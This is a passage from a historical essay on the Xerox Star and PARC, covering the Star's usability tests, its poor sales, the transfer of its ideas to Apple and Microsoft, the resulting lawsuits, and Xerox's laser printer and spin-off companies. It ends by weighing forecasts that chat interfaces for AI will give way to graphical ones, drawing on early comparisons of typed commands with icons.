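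Smith and colleagues write that everyone found this design simple and trouble-free, but the test report shows that people still clicked too many times about as often as before. The designers accepted this because they wanted a quick way to select whole words and sentences. Four people per design is also too few to trust the exact ranking. Still, the designers had expected all six original designs to work, and the test showed that not all of them did.

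Four designers each drew a set of 17 icons, and five people tried each set. In the three sets without labels, people misread about a quarter of the icons at first. One participant thought the symbol for a group of users showed cemetery plots. After a little practice, people recognized the icons in all four sets about equally well. But they took longer to find a particular icon on a crowded screen with the labeled set, 2.5 seconds compared with 2.0 for the others.

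Participants mostly preferred either the labeled set or the one with the most varied shapes. Xerox instead chose a set of mostly white icons because they stood out best when they turned black. Bewley and colleagues say the tests were most useful for identifying individual icons that needed redrawing.

The drawing program gave the designers more trouble, because they had taken the idea of a few generic commands too far. One click selected the end of a line and two clicks selected the whole line, so the Move key stretched the line after one click and moved it after two. Three beginners kept making mistakes with this. The team added separate commands for stretching lines and drawing new ones, then repeated the test. Four people using the new version averaged 9 minutes per task, compared with 18 minutes for three people using the old one.

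This improvement required another mode. The keyboard had no room for more keys, so some existing keys had to change meaning while the user was drawing. The testers add that videotapes of people struggling convinced the designers more than the numbers did.

The Star also departed from Kay's overlapping windows. Smith and colleagues had noticed that many Alto users spent an "inordinate amount of time" arranging their windows, and Johnson and colleagues say that people in early tests usually moved windows to avoid overlap. The Star therefore automatically arranged up to six windows without overlap, although property sheets could still cover part of a document. None of these accounts includes figures for the time spent, so this finding is weaker than the ones about the mouse. It may also have depended on the Star's large screen. When Xerox later made a 15-inch screen standard, it let windows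 overlap by default.

The Star's testers never compared icons with typed commands. Bewley and colleagues considered the question too vague to test and were satisfied that people found icons acceptable. The tests are good evidence about how to design a graphical interface, but not evidence that pointing is better than typing.

### Why few companies bought it

Expectations were high at first. Fortune's *Xerox xooms toward the office of the future* (1981) described a machine for professionals earning up to $60,000 a year, whose employers could justify spending about $15,000 on each. One consultant estimated that a petroleum engineer with a Star could do the work of two or three.

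The Star initially sold for $16,500 per workstation, including software. Buyers also needed other equipment, because the Star was designed to share printers and file storage over a network. In February 1984, The Wall Street Journal's *Xerox Corp. Unveils 2 Star System Models; Cuts Price on Another* (1984) reported that Xerox was cutting the price of a "slow-selling" Star workstation from $15,055 to $9,995. *Xerox Star and Macintosh*, a comparison from the period, gives the price of the laser printer as $38,000. At the reduced workstation price, three workstations and a printer cost about $68,000, not including a machine to store shared files.

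That comparison puts sales at probably no more than 10,000 Stars, while DigiBarn Computer Museum's *xerox 8010* gives a total of "tens of thousands". The lower figure dates from when the Star was still on sale, which may explain part of the difference.

Johnson and colleagues blame several of their own decisions. They had priced the Star like a minicomputer or a dedicated word processor, which several people could share, but it sat on one person's desk and competed with much cheaper personal computers. The designers were so absorbed in the Star that they had paid little attention to those machines. Other people at Xerox had noticed the personal computer market, and Fortune reported that the company was about to introduce a $5,500 desktop computer that could run hundreds of existing programs.

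The Star was also slow. The designers had not set firm targets for speed, and they came to believe they should have set them and removed any feature that missed them. They could also have made the machine feel faster without speeding it up, for example by responding to the user's latest action first and redrawing the rest of the screen later.

Customers could run only the programs Xerox supplied. The designers had made the Star consistent by building it as one large program in which every part depended on the others, so even Xerox found it hard to add anything. The designers now think people should have been able to extend the Star as they had the Alto.

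The most serious omission was a spreadsheet, which Johnson and colleagues think may have done more than word processing to bring personal computers into business. Like PARC's researchers, the Star's designers overlooked its importance, and they treated documents as the machine's main purpose. One of their 1982 articles lists a calculator similar to VisiCalc, the popular spreadsheet program, but according to the retrospective, the Star initially had no spreadsheet and much of its specification was never built.

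Xerox also kept many of the Star's supporting technologies to itself because it feared losing its lead, and other companies' alternatives became the standards. Some of the people who developed Interpress, Xerox's language for describing pages to a printer, left to found Adobe, where they developed the widely used PostScript. Ethernet was an exception, since Xerox had published its specification with Intel and Digital Equipment in 1980.

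The retrospective contains little about how Xerox sold the Star. According to The Wall Street Journal, company officials admitted to doing a "lousy job" of marketing their computers, and early versions had operating problems. The importance of each of these causes is hard to separate because they all affected the same product at the same time.

Xerox could have avoided some of the Star's problems more easily than others. It could have set speed targets, added a spreadsheet or trained its sales force better. Making the Star cheap would have been harder because, as *Xerox Star and Macintosh* points out, only minicomputer-class hardware was powerful enough when Xerox conceived the system. A company that invents an AI product could make the same management mistakes without facing the same hardware problem.

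### ViewPoint and the designers' second thoughts

Xerox began working on the Star's problems almost immediately. In 1985 it released ViewPoint, a rewritten version made up of separate programs, each registered with the system for the kind of file it handled. Customers could choose the programs they wanted, including a spreadsheet. The new workstation cost $6,340 with software, less than 40 percent of the Star's original price, and could take an extra processor to run IBM PC programs.

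Johnson and colleagues say this brought the price into line with competitors' prices. But by then businesses had spent four more years buying other companies' computers and software. Xerox eventually gave up on the special workstation and sold the software for ordinary PCs.

In 1989 the designers still believed in most of their original ideas. They wrote that the days of cryptic command languages "should have passed long ago", and they still favored icons, generic commands and a pointing device, though not necessarily a mouse. They said the move from shared to personal computers had nothing to do with Xerox or PARC.

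They also warned other designners not to be dogmatic about the desktop metaphor or direct manipulation. "Remembering and typing is sometimes better than seeing and pointing," they wrote. Their example was a folder of several hundred files. Someone who knows a file's name should be able to type it instead of scrolling to find its icon.

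## How the ideas reached the Macintosh and Windows, and what Xerox earned

In January 1983, less than two years after Xerox announced the Star, Apple introduced the Lisa, an office computer with a mouse, windows and icons. The Macintosh, a smaller and much cheaper machine, came out a year later, and Microsoft released the first version of Windows in November 1985. Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs had toured PARC with Xerox's agreement, and the ideas also left PARC in other ways. Both facts are missing from the popular story, in which Jobs took the graphical interface from PARC after a single tour and Microsoft then took it from Apple.

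### What Jobs saw at PARC

Jobs and other Apple employees visited PARC in November 1979 for a demonstration of Smalltalk. The date comes from a complaint Xerox later filed against Apple. Judge Walker (1990) repeated Xerox's version of events in *Xerox Corp. v. Apple Computer, Inc.* without deciding whether it was true.

Accounts differ on why Xerox let the visitors in. Alvy (2017), in *Otra versión sobre la visita de Steve Jobs y su equipo*, a post on a Spanish technology blog, retells the traditional version, in which Jobs offered Xerox an option to buy Apple shares in exchange for the visit. Satell (2026), in *The Myth of Xerox PARC and Steve Jobs*, writes that Jobs was there because Xerox had already invested in Apple at a bargain price. In both versions, the visit was part of a business deal that let Xerox buy Apple shares.

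Alan Kay, who was there, thinks people make too much of Jobs's visit. Alvy reports Kay as saying that more than a thousand people had already seen the Alto in similar demonstrations. In 1977 *Scientific American* also printed pictures of its screen and explained how it worked, so millions of readers could have seen much the same thing two years before Jobs did. But a magazine could not show how quickly a menu appeared or how text scrolled, and Jobs may have learned that from the visit.

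Kay also says that Jobs missed several parts of the demonstration, including Smalltalk's way of building programs from objects. *The Xerox Alto, Smalltalk, and rewriting a running GUI*, a 2017 article, describes how this allowed its writer to change the scrollbar code in the 1976 version of Smalltalk while it was running on a restored Alto.

Bruce Horn was a student in Kay's group from 1973 to 1981 and then went to Apple, where he designed the Finder, the Macintosh's program for handling files. In *On Xerox, Apple, and Progress*, he agrees that Jobs saw windows, pop-up menus and text selection with a mouse. He says the Lisa's designers combined their own ideas with what they could remember of the demonstration. His work on the Macintosh gives him a reason to stress its originality, but he also thinks Xerox's software was more advanced than Apple's.

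Xerox's complaint gives Apple less credit. It alleges that Apple began developing the Lisa shortly after June 1981, when Xerox licensed a later version of Smalltalk to Apple. But *inventing the lisa* (2001) quotes a comment that a paper on the Lisa's interface includes screenshots from before the PARC visits. If that is right, Apple was already working on the Lisa in 1979, though the early screens may not have looked like the finished product. The complaint also describes the Star as a PARC project, a mistake that annoyed the Star's designers.

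The Lisa's icons probably didn't come from the visit. The article on the restored Alto credits Smalltalk with icons, but Xerox said in its complaint that Smalltalk had none, and Horn says it had nothing like the Finder. Apple's designers could have seen icons on the Star, which Xerox had been showing to customers since April 1981.

### Other routes out of PARC

Larry Tesler, who had designed the Gypsy editor, left for Apple in 1980. According to IEEE Spectrum, he had spent his last year at PARC flying around the country with the Notetaker, a portable computer that ran Smalltalk and fit under an airplane seat. Xerox executives told him they would buy 20,000 if he talked to a colleague in Virginia, and then to another in Connecticut, but the meeting that could have approved the purchase never took place.

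By then Tesler had met some of Apple's engineers. When he told Robert Taylor that there were smart people outside PARC, Taylor told him to hire them. Tesler replied that there were hundreds of them, and he says he decided at that moment to leave.

Charles Simonyi, who had worked on the Bravo editor, left PARC for Microsoft in 1981. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, has written that Simonyi showed him a graphical interface in 1980 and that their discussion afterwards "helped set the company's agenda for the next 15 years." *Bill Gates’ fanciful memory*, a blog post, accuses Gates of claiming all the credit for the graphical interface, but in the passage it quotes, Gates says that someone else introduced him to the idea. The post is right that Apple released its products first.

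By 1985 Kay and Dan Ingalls were also working at Apple. Horn cautions against reading too much into such moves, because Apple's machines were so different that former Xerox employees could reuse less of their earlier work than people assume.

PARC's researchers also explained their ideas in print. In BYTE, a magazine for computer enthusiasts, a member of Kay's group described how overlapping windows helped with the problem of modes. In some systems, a programmer had to leave editing mode before running a program. With each activity in its own window, the programmer could switch between them freely.

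Other companies may have picked up ideas on tours. Adam Osborne reportedly visited PARC about nine months before he introduced the Osborne I portable computer in 1981. Pictures of the Notetaker were on display when he visited.

### What Apple changed

The Macintosh differed from both the Smalltalk system that Jobs saw and the Star that Xerox sold.

| | Smalltalk on the Alto | Star | Macintosh |
|---|---|---|---|
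| Mouse buttons | Three | Two | One |
| Commands | Pop-up menus | Mainly command keys and property sheets | Menu bar |
| Moving a file | No file icons | Select it, press Move, point to the destination | Drag its icon |
| Windows | Overlapping, but covered ones needed a click to redraw | Up to six, arranged without overlap | Overlapping, with automatic redrawing |
| Price at launch | Not a commercial product | $16,500 or $16,995 (accounts differ) | $2,495 |

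Apple's overlapping windows resulted partly from a misunderstanding. In Smalltalk, a program could not draw in a window that another window partly covered, and the user had to click on a window to restore its contents. Bill Atkinson, who wrote the Lisa's graphics software, assumed that Xerox had solved this problem, and he devised a fast way to track the visible parts of each window and draw only those. Apple's version of the feature was therefore better than Xerox's.

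Horn credits the Lisa group with pull-down menus and the clipboard, which holds cut or copied material, although Gypsy already had something like a clipboard. He credits the Macintosh group with control panels, dragging files, and desk accessories, which were small programs such as a calculator. He says one Macintosh feature, Tesler's method of selecting text and then cutting and pasting it without modes, was identical to its PARC version.

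People at Apple disagreed about some of the credit. *Apple Lisa/Mac and Xerox Alto/Star history* (Casner, 2010) relays an account by Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project. Raskin claimed to have created click-and-drag and thought Horn agreed that it came from Apple. In *Bruce Horn Response*, Horn complained that Raskin had misquoted him. Horn's original claim covered only dragging files, and that narrower claim is easier to defend because Xerox had already tested dragging as a way to select text on the Star.

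The Lisa cost $9,995, the same as a Star workstation after Xerox's price cut in 1984. The Macintosh cost a quarter of that. It had 128 kilobytes of memory, as much as the standard Alto, and sold for less than a seventh of what an early Alto had cost to build. Because of the savings in its design, it could not properly run several programs at once. Horn says the designers regretted many of their compromises but doubts that they could have finished a more ambitious machine.

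Apple's customers could see that its computers resembled Xerox's Star. At a show in 1984, the organizers put Xerox's display next to Apple's. Danish (1984), in *A Tribute to Apple's STAR Marketing*, told readers of a Macintosh newsletter that the Star had "pioneered the Lisa and Macintosh way of doing things."

### Windows and the lawsuits

Apple wanted Microsoft to write programs for the Macintosh, so between 1981 and 1984 it shared sample code and technical details with Microsoft, starting well before the computer went on sale. Horn believes this gave Microsoft's designers a template for Windows. He thinks the Macintosh's underlying design is much closer to that of Windows than to that of anything from Xerox.

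The first version of Windows ran on top of DOS, and its windows could not overlap. That made it cruder than the Macintosh, but people could run it on the IBM-compatible PCs they already had. Apple and Xerox tied their interfaces to their own hardware, while many companies made IBM-compatible PCs, so Microsoft could reach far more buyers than Apple without building computers. Windows eventually became the standard on PCs.

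Apple complained when Windows appeared, and it signed an agreement with Microsoft in 1985. The appeals court's opinion in a later lawsuit, *Apple Computer, Inc. v Microsoft Corp* (Rymer, 1994), sets out the terms. Microsoft received the right to keep using the visual displays in Windows 1.0 that derived from the Lisa and Macintosh, and to use them in future products. In return, Apple could use any new displays that Microsoft created over the next five years. Microsoft also promised to improve Word for the Macintosh and to delay the PC version of Excel, its spreadsheet.

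Apple's first draft would have limited the license to the look of Windows 1.0. Microsoft rejected that wording, and Apple signed without it. In March 1988 Apple sued Microsoft over Windows 2.03, which it thought looked too much like a Macintosh. It also sued Hewlett-Packard over NewWave, a program that ran with Windows.

Apple wanted the courts to compare the screens as a whole. Instead they took the screens apart:

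1. They set aside everything that Apple had licensed. This covered more than 90 percent of the disputed features in Windows and two-thirds of those in NewWave.
2. They set aside general ideas, such as windows, menus and icons that represent office objects, because copyright protects only a particular way of expressing an idea. In an earlier case about jeweled pins shaped like bees, the same appeals court had refused to let one jeweler own the idea of a bee pin.
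3. So little remained that Apple could win only by showing that the works were virtually identical, and Apple did not contest that point.

Apple lost in the trial court and again on appeal in September 1994. Overlapping windows were among the few features that Windows 1.0 had lacked, so the license did not cover them, but the courts found that copyright did not protect them. The appeals court added that the idea of a desktop metaphor "concededly came from Xerox."

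Xerox had gone to court as well. It wanted to license the Star's software, but it said that every company except Sun Microsystems and Metaphor Computer Systems had stayed away for fear that Apple would sue them. Xerox asked the court to declare that it owned the Star's design and to cancel Apple's copyright registrations, and it sought $25 million for unfair business practices. It did not accuse Apple of infringing its copyright.

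In 1990 Walker rejected five of Xerox's six claims. He held that courts had no power to cancel a copyright registration in this way, and that the unfair competition claims were copyright claims under another name. He wrote that if Apple had copied Xerox's material, Xerox should sue for infringement, and that federal law offered "no relief for commercial disappointment." He gave Xerox more time to support its sixth claim with evidence that it reasonably feared a lawsuit from Apple. Tech Monitor reported that Xerox planned to appeal.

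Walker's ruling did not decide whether Apple had copied the Star. Xerox could not have done much about Smalltalk either, since it did not claim to have published the program or registered its copyright.

### The case against Xerox

In 1988 Douglas Smith and Robert Alexander published *Fumbling the Future*, whose subtitle says that Xerox "invented, then ignored, the first personal computer." A good deal of evidence supports the charge. PARC proposed the Alto III, a mass-produced version of its Alto computer, and Xerox turned it down on August 18, 1976. Kay told IEEE Spectrum that the decision also hurt PARC's research. The researchers had expected to replace their Altos after three years with machines ten times as fast. Instead they kept the Altos and tried to get their existing work turned into products.

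The following year PARC gave a demonstration for Xerox's managers in Boca Raton, Florida. The staff rehearsed on a Hollywood sound stage and rented an air-conditioning truck from an airport to cool the computers. The managers liked it, but Jack Goldman, the head of research, later said of the result that "the battle was won, but the patient died." An internal Xerox paper in the archive of the Computer History Museum (2024) urged top management to get a "firm and uncomplicated understanding" of what entering the information business would involve.

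Xerox spent years developing the Star and put it on sale before Apple had a graphical computer, so it is too strong to say that the company ignored PARC's work. Rejecting the Alto III was not obviously foolish either, because an Alto still cost about $12,000 to build, before profit or selling costs. Xerox could have sold some to large customers, as it later did with the Star, but it could not yet have made a cheap personal computer.

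Xerox's managers also had to respond urgently to Canon and Ricoh, which were selling small, simple copiers that needed less maintenance than Xerox's large ones. The management magazine strategy+business suggests that top executives missed the start of personal computing because they were busy defending the copier business. That explains the neglect better than a lack of imagination does, although PARC's work gave Xerox more warning than most companies had.

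### The laser printer

Xerox's defenders point above all to the laser printer. Gary Starkweather invented it, using a laser to draw a page on the light-sensitive drum of a copier. The first product, the 9700, came out in 1977 and printed two pages a second. It went mainly to data centers, where banks, utilities and credit card companies used it to print bills and statements. According to Xerox (2017), it routinely brought in more than $1 billion a year.

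That figure is revenue, not profit, and it comes from a company blog. But IEEE Spectrum concluded in 1985 that profits from laser printing had repaid Xerox's investment in PARC's first decade "with interest." ETHW, an engineering history website, cites the writer Malcolm Gladwell's stronger claim that the printer paid for every other PARC project many times over.

Goldman had told Xerox's executives to expect nothing of business value for five years but something within ten, according to *A History of Silicon Valley*. PARC opened in 1970, so the 9700 came within the ten years. Satell calls Xerox's research strategy a model for other companies and says it probably saved Xerox.

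Xerox deserves credit for paying for the research, but it came close to losing the laser printer, the product that justified the expense. In 1972 the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked for bids on five laser printers, and a Xerox executive refused to let the company bid because it might lose $150,000 on repairs. Two years later a committee was about to choose a rival technology based on picture tubes. Goldman commandeered a plane on a Monday night, flew two vice presidents to Palo Alto to see the laser printer working, and had them back for a meeting on Wednesday morning, after which the committee changed course.

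Xerox then missed much of the market for small laser printers. Starkweather recalled that its marketing and planning staff could not at first see how such a machine would make money. By the time they thought of selling the paper and toner it would use, other companies were already selling such printers. Xerox had once had plain-paper copying to itself, but it had to share the wider laser printer market with IBM and Canon, according to the Computer History Museum's *Laser Printers*.

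### What the copier had taught Xerox

How Xerox made money from copiers helps explain both the success and the failures. *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002) discusses the company's first great product, the 914 copier of 1959. It cost about $2,000 to make, while a typical office copying machine sold for $300. Consultants working for IBM concluded that the 914 had no future in offices.

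Xerox, then called Haloid, leased the machine instead of selling it. Customers paid $95 a month, which included 2,000 copies, and 4 cents for each additional copy. It turned out that they made about 2,000 copies a day. Over 20 working days that is 40,000 copies, so the monthly bill would be

$95 + (38,000 × $0.04) = $1,615.

At that rate, a machine would earn back its manufacturing cost in less than two months, not counting service. Annual revenue rose from $30 million to $2.5 billion by 1972.

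Xerox learned from this to build fast machines for large customers, lease them through its own sales force and make its money by charging for each page. The 9700 fit this business well because it was in effect a very fast copier that took its originals from a computer. A small printer looked unattractive for the same reason a slow copier did. A personal computer fit even less well, because Xerox couldn't charge for it by the page and its buyers wanted programs and equipment from many companies. Xerox sold the Star much as it sold copiers, as a complete system from a single supplier.

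### The companies that left

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom test this explanation on companies that took PARC's technology elsewhere, using Chesbrough's survey of 35 businesses that came out of Xerox's research centers between 1979 and 1998. The survey included only companies that were new and separate from Xerox, used technology that a Xerox research center had worked on for at least a year, and employed at least one researcher who had left Xerox with that technology. This excludes Apple and Microsoft, so the survey provides little evidence about the graphical interface.

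The two authors chose six of the 35 for closer study:

- **3Com** sold Ethernet equipment. Its founder, Robert Metcalfe, had led the development of Ethernet at PARC, and Xerox licensed the patents to him for $1,000. Xerox wanted Ethernet to spread so that its printers would work with other companies' computers. 3Com did best selling add-on cards for IBM PCs through independent dealers.
- **Adobe** planned to sell complete publishing systems, as Xerox might have done. Jobs told its founders that he wanted only their software, and licensing it to computer and printer makers became their business.
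- **SynOptics** intended to install fiber-optic networks but switched to equipment that used the copper wiring IBM's customers already had.
- **Documentum** made software for managing documents. It worked with customers' existing computers and at first relied heavily on Xerox's sales force.
- **Metaphor**, which David Liddle of the Star project co-founded, sold complete systems for searching company databases. IBM bought it in 1991 for less than investors had put in.
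- **LiveWorks** sold electronic whiteboards, never found a way to make a profit, and closed in 1997.

The first three dropped their original plans, while Metaphor and LiveWorks changed theirs very little. This supports the idea that PARC's inventions needed ways of making money other than the one Xerox knew. But the six cases were chosen to illustrate the paper's argument, and the paper says they are not a representative sample. Liddle also disputes its reading of Metaphor, arguing that such a company had to build the whole system because there were no standard parts to buy.

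Chesbrough (2003) later analyzed all 35 spin-offs in *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies*. Those with more venture capitalists on their boards did better financially, and those with a Xerox insider as chief executive did worse. Investors may have joined the more promising companies, so the pattern does not prove that they caused the success. Chesbrough's interviews suggest that Xerox kept its spin-offs looking for customers too close to its own business.

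In June 2000 the stock market valued 3Com at about $17 billion and Adobe at more than $15 billion, compared with roughly $13 billion for Xerox. The first two figures overstate what Xerox lost, because technology shares were still very expensive that month and both companies had spent well over a decade developing products of their own. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom also doubt that Xerox would have run Ethernet as 3Com did. If they are right, much of 3Com's value would never have been created at Xerox.

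Xerox moved from leaving its spin-offs alone to investing in them through a formal venture program, as Chesbrough describes in *Graceful Exits and Missed Opportunities*. It owned more than 30 percent of Documentum when that company went public in 1996, a stake worth about $100 million by the end of the first day of trading. Chesbrough also finds that Xerox gave up much larger gains by withdrawing from businesses it considered marginal.

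Smith and Alexander are therefore right about the personal computer, but their title doesn't describe PARC as a whole. Xerox lost the personal computer market, where its prices were too high and its experience with copiers was little help, but it made billions in another market where it needed that experience.

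## The forecast that chat will give way to a graphical interface for AI

People use chatbots such as ChatGPT by typing a request and reading the answer, much as people used time-sharing terminals in the 1960s. Many writers expect a graphical interface to replace the text box, just as windows and icons replaced typed commands on personal computers. But the best-known people who make this comparison disagree about which stage of that change AI has reached.

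### Where AI fits in the old story

In 2023 Bill Gates wrote in *The Age of AI has Begun* that two demonstrations in his lifetime had struck him as revolutionary. The first was the graphical interface that Charles Simonyi showed him in 1980. The second was in September 2022, when OpenAI's GPT model correctly answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions from an advanced high school biology exam. Gates had given OpenAI that challenge a few months earlier and expected it to take two or three years.

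Gates expects people eventually to control their computers mainly by writing requests in plain English instead of clicking on menus, so AI would replace the graphical interface. This forecast is separate from his point about the exam, which showed what GPT could do rather than how people would operate it. He was not claiming there that a chatbot works like a desktop.

In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Andrej Karpathy compared LLMs with the computers of the 1960s. LLMs are expensive to run, so companies keep them in data centers and many people share them over a network. Typing to ChatGPT feels to him like using an operating system through a terminal. Some programs built on LLMs have their own buttons and panels, but he thinks nobody has yet invented a graphical interface for AI that works across all tasks.

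Jakob Nielsen, a usability specialist with more than 40 years in the field, divides the history differently. Nielsen (2023), in *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, counts only three ways of operating a computer:

1. In batch processing, users hand over all their instructions at once.
2. With commands, which arrived with time-sharing around 1964, users give one order at a time and decide on the next after seeing what happened. Nielsen puts DOS, the Macintosh and the smartphone in this category because a click on a menu is an order, just like a typed line.
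3. With AI, users describe the result they want and leave the steps to the system. Nielsen asked for a magazine cover showing a cowboy in a space suit under two red moons, and had four pictures in seconds. In the Photoshop of 2021, he says, this would have taken hundreds of commands.

Karpathy thinks AI is still waiting for the change from terminals to graphical screens, but Nielsen thinks it has already gone beyond both. In *Intent by Discovery*, a later update to his scheme, Nielsen calls the graphical interface "a massive leap" but says the shift from typing commands to clicking them was much smaller than the one AI is causing.

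Gates and Nielsen both place AI after the graphical interface, but Gates says the last change of similar size was the graphical interface, while Nielsen says it was time-sharing. If Nielsen is right, programmers' move from punched cards to terminals is a better precedent for AI than the work at PARC.

The three also predict different things. The journalist John Battelle, who started out at a magazine about the Macintosh, makes a more emphatic version of Gates's forecast. In *WYSIWYG Is Dead. Long Live WYSIWYG*, Battelle (2026) writes that the graphical era is ending and that "What You *Say* Is What You Get" will follow it, although he admits that the new interface has not had its Macintosh moment. Karpathy thinks AI may get a general graphical interface but does not know what it will look like. Nielsen predicted that people would both state what they want in words and click on things. In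 his update, he says the graphical interface will be "demoted" to a place where people inspect and correct the AI's work.

Nielsen's forecast is the safest because it would be wrong only if either typed requests or buttons nearly disappeared.

Karpathy's comparison is the most detailed, and part of it depends on the high cost of computing power, which is a factor again today. But that cost does not explain why people type to chatbots. PARC's graphical interface had to wait for cheap memory, whereas chatbot users already have screens that can show any image. Cheaper chips might let people run LLMs on their own computers, but somebody would still have to work out a good design for a graphical interface for AI.

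### Did people work better with icons?

The forecast that chat will give way to a graphical interface also assumes that people gave up typed commands because pointing was better. The Star's testers never checked whether it was. Researchers elsewhere did, and they found a smaller advantage for the graphical interface than its later market success would suggest.

In *User performance with command, menu, and iconic interfaces* (1985), John Whiteside and colleagues measured the performance and reactions of 76 people, with varying computer experience, on seven systems that used typed commands, menus or icons. Some systems were much easier to use than others, but this depended on how carefully they were designed, not on whether they used commands, menus or icons. People had trouble with feedback, help and finding their way around in all three styles.

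Whiteside and two of his co-authors, Dennis Wixon and Sandra Jones, worked at Digital Equipment Corporation, as the byline of an earlier paper shows (Good, Whiteside and colleagues, 1984). Digital sold computers, so the researchers were not independent of the industry they studied.

Wixon later argued that the question was a poor one. *Interface Style and Eclecticism* (Wixon and Good, 1987) points out that real programs mix interface styles. In MacWrite, the Macintosh's word processor, people edited text directly on the page, chose text styles from a menu and filled in forms. Wixon and Good still thought that well-designed direct manipulation could let more people forget about the computer and concentrate on their work, and that speech recognition might do this even better.

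The results of a smaller experiment at the University of Maryland favored icons. In *A Study of File Manipulation by Novices Using Commands vs. Direct Manipulation*, Margono and Shneiderman had 30 people create, copy, rename and erase a file on both a Macintosh and an IBM PC running DOS. None of them had used either machine before. They typed commands on the PC, while on the Macintosh they copied a file by selecting its icon and choosing Duplicate from a menu. Participants could practice twice, for up to 20 minutes on each machine, and then did the tasks from memory.

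| | Macintosh | IBM PC with DOS |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for the four tasks | 4.80 minutes | 5.77 minutes |
| Average number of errors | 0.80 | 2.03 |
| Average satisfaction, on a 7-point scale | 5.37 | 3.80 |
| Participants who preferred it | 18 | 10 |

The Macintosh saved about a minute, but the evidence for that difference is fairly weak. If the two machines were equally fast, a gap that large would still appear by chance in nearly one experiment in ten, and researchers usually want that chance to be no more than one in twenty. The difference in errors is much more reliable. The times also include some coaching, because the experimenters sat beside the participants and helped when they got stuck.

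Half of the participants also had trouble remembering when and how to select, open or drag on the Macintosh, and five struggled with the mouse throughout. More than half thought the PC's commands were easy to remember. Ben Shneiderman had invented the term "direct manipulation" four years earlier, so he had a stake in the outcome.

None of this is much evidence about people who use a computer every day, but another comparison included some of them. Six beginners and six experts did 20 tasks with a desktop interface, and six of each did them with a conventional menu system. The desktop was significantly better for both groups, although its experts had about 3,700 hours of experience and the menu experts had 7,500. This is the best result for the graphical interface here, but the comparison was with menus, not typed commands.

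By 1990 companies were selling graphical interfaces on the promise of higher productivity. Microsoft released Windows 3.0 that year, and it also paid for a study by the consultants Temple, Barker and Sloane that favored graphical interfaces. Butler Cox Foundation's *Workstation Networks* (1991), a report for managers of corporate computer systems, promised "measurable increases in user productivity". It drew on interviews with more than 100 people at computer suppliers, as well as some customers. It also warned that experienced users might find the new interfaces tedious and long-winded. Several software companies had just responded to this complaint by adding toolbars, which put the most common commands one click away.

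In the trial that most resembles chat, however, typing was usually faster than using a graphical interface. In Seattle, 16 doctors at the Department of Veterans Affairs volunteered to enter a standard set of medical orders twice, once through an ordinary graphical interface with menus and dialog boxes and once through a command line that accepted simple natural language. Thirteen of the 16 were faster when they typed, and the average saving was 16 minutes. Unlike many people using an unfamiliar program, the doctors already knew the words for what they wanted to order.

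Graphical interfaces probably helped beginners make fewer mistakes than they would have made with DOS. But the evidence doesn't show that graphical interfaces are generally better than text. DOS was hard partly because a missing space could ruin a command, whereas a chatbot accepts a request with several spelling mistakes. If DOS's strictness was the main reason people left the command line, they have much less reason to leave chat.

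### What typing a request makes hard

Chat shares some of the command line's other problems. *AI-Instruments* (Riche, Offenwanger and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the command lines of the 1960s. The paper says that ordinary language has made computers easier for the public to use, but that people still have to give instructions as one line of text after another.

One difficulty with chat is finding out what the system can do, because an empty text box doesn't list the available commands as a menu does. Brad Myers, who has studied interface components for decades, adds that people often do not know what things are called. In *Intelligent Interaction Techniques (IIxT)*, Myers (2026) argues that menus teach the vocabulary of a task as people browse them. Someone who has never heard the word "kerning" is unlikely to ask a chatbot to adjust it, but might find it in a menu and try it.

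People who know what they want can still find it hard to put into words, a difficulty Nielsen calls the articulation barrier. He thinks that about half the people in rich countries are probably not articulate enough to get good results from chatbots, but this figure is a guess based on literacy research, not on tests of people using chatbots. Unlike a reading test, a chatbot can also ask what someone meant. Nielsen is more convincing when he says that people can pick a style they like from a gallery of pictures more easily than they can describe it.

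Text is also a clumsy way to point. Suppose a user wants to repaint one car in a photograph of a dozen parked cars. They could select it with one click of a mouse, but in a text box they have to describe it, perhaps as the third from the left in the back row, and then check that the AI picked the right one. A 1970s system called Put-That-There let people say those three words while pointing, and it identified the object they meant by "that" and the place they meant by "there". Myers says that some AI systems can now detect what a user has selected, but he knows of none that match each word to what the user was pointing at when they said it.

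Chat works worst for comparing and revising results. When someone uses it to generate pictures, each new attempt appears at the bottom of the conversation, so a person who liked the third picture better than the tenth has to scroll back for it. Asking for a small change can alter other parts of the picture, and repeating the same request usually gives a different result. Riche and colleagues describe the process as linear trial and error. It suits people who know what they want, but designers often discover what they want only by looking at several alternatives.

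Chat can still be a good interface for some tasks. Myers keeps about 30 apps on the first screens of his phone and taps them, but he types the names of most of the others. He prefers to find files by looking through folders, but he finds email almost entirely by searching for words. He then wants to see the matching messages in a list, where he can delete each one with a key. The Star's designers had reached a similar conclusion about large folders.

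### Turning prompts into tools

Riche and colleagues at Microsoft tried to keep the flexibility of a written request without the conversation. In AI-Instruments, a request becomes an object on the screen that the user can move, reuse and apply to other things. In their example, a woman called Emma wants a picture for a post about feeling peaceful outdoors.

1. Emma asks an image model for a bird but does not like the style of the drawing.
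2. She drags the bird into a "container", a box that produces variations of whatever is inside it. This one varies the artistic style, so she can see several versions together, and she picks a simple drawing.
3. She drags that drawing into a second container, labeled "different types of bird". It produces other species in the same style.
4. She places a "lens" around one of the earlier pictures, and the program draws a landscape around the bird.

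Here Emma reuses the simple style by dragging a picture, whereas in a chat she would have had to describe it in words each time she wanted another bird. She can also go back to any earlier version because it is still on the screen.

Another tool breaks an existing picture down into fragments of text, each describing one of its features, and changing a fragment produces a new picture. A brush applies the user's request only to the part of an image they paint over, such as changing the color of one area of a castle.

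In an ordinary drawing program, a programmer had to write the code for each brush. In AI-Instruments, the user can make a new brush by typing what it should do, and the AI can suggest tools to suit the picture. This partly revives Alan Kay's plan for the Dynabook, whose owners were supposed to make their own tools. Emma does not have to learn to program, so she avoids the problem that defeated Kay's adult students. But she has less control than they would have had, because she cannot see or correct the procedure behind her brush.

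Twelve people tried AI-Instruments and compared it with typing prompts. From their comments, Riche and colleagues concluded that the tools could help with all the difficulties the team had identified. This shows that people could understand the idea, but not that they would finish sooner or make better pictures. The tests also used images, where pointing has the greatest advantage. Alternative drafts of a legal contract would be much harder to compare at a glance than pictures of birds.

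### Making old controls smarter

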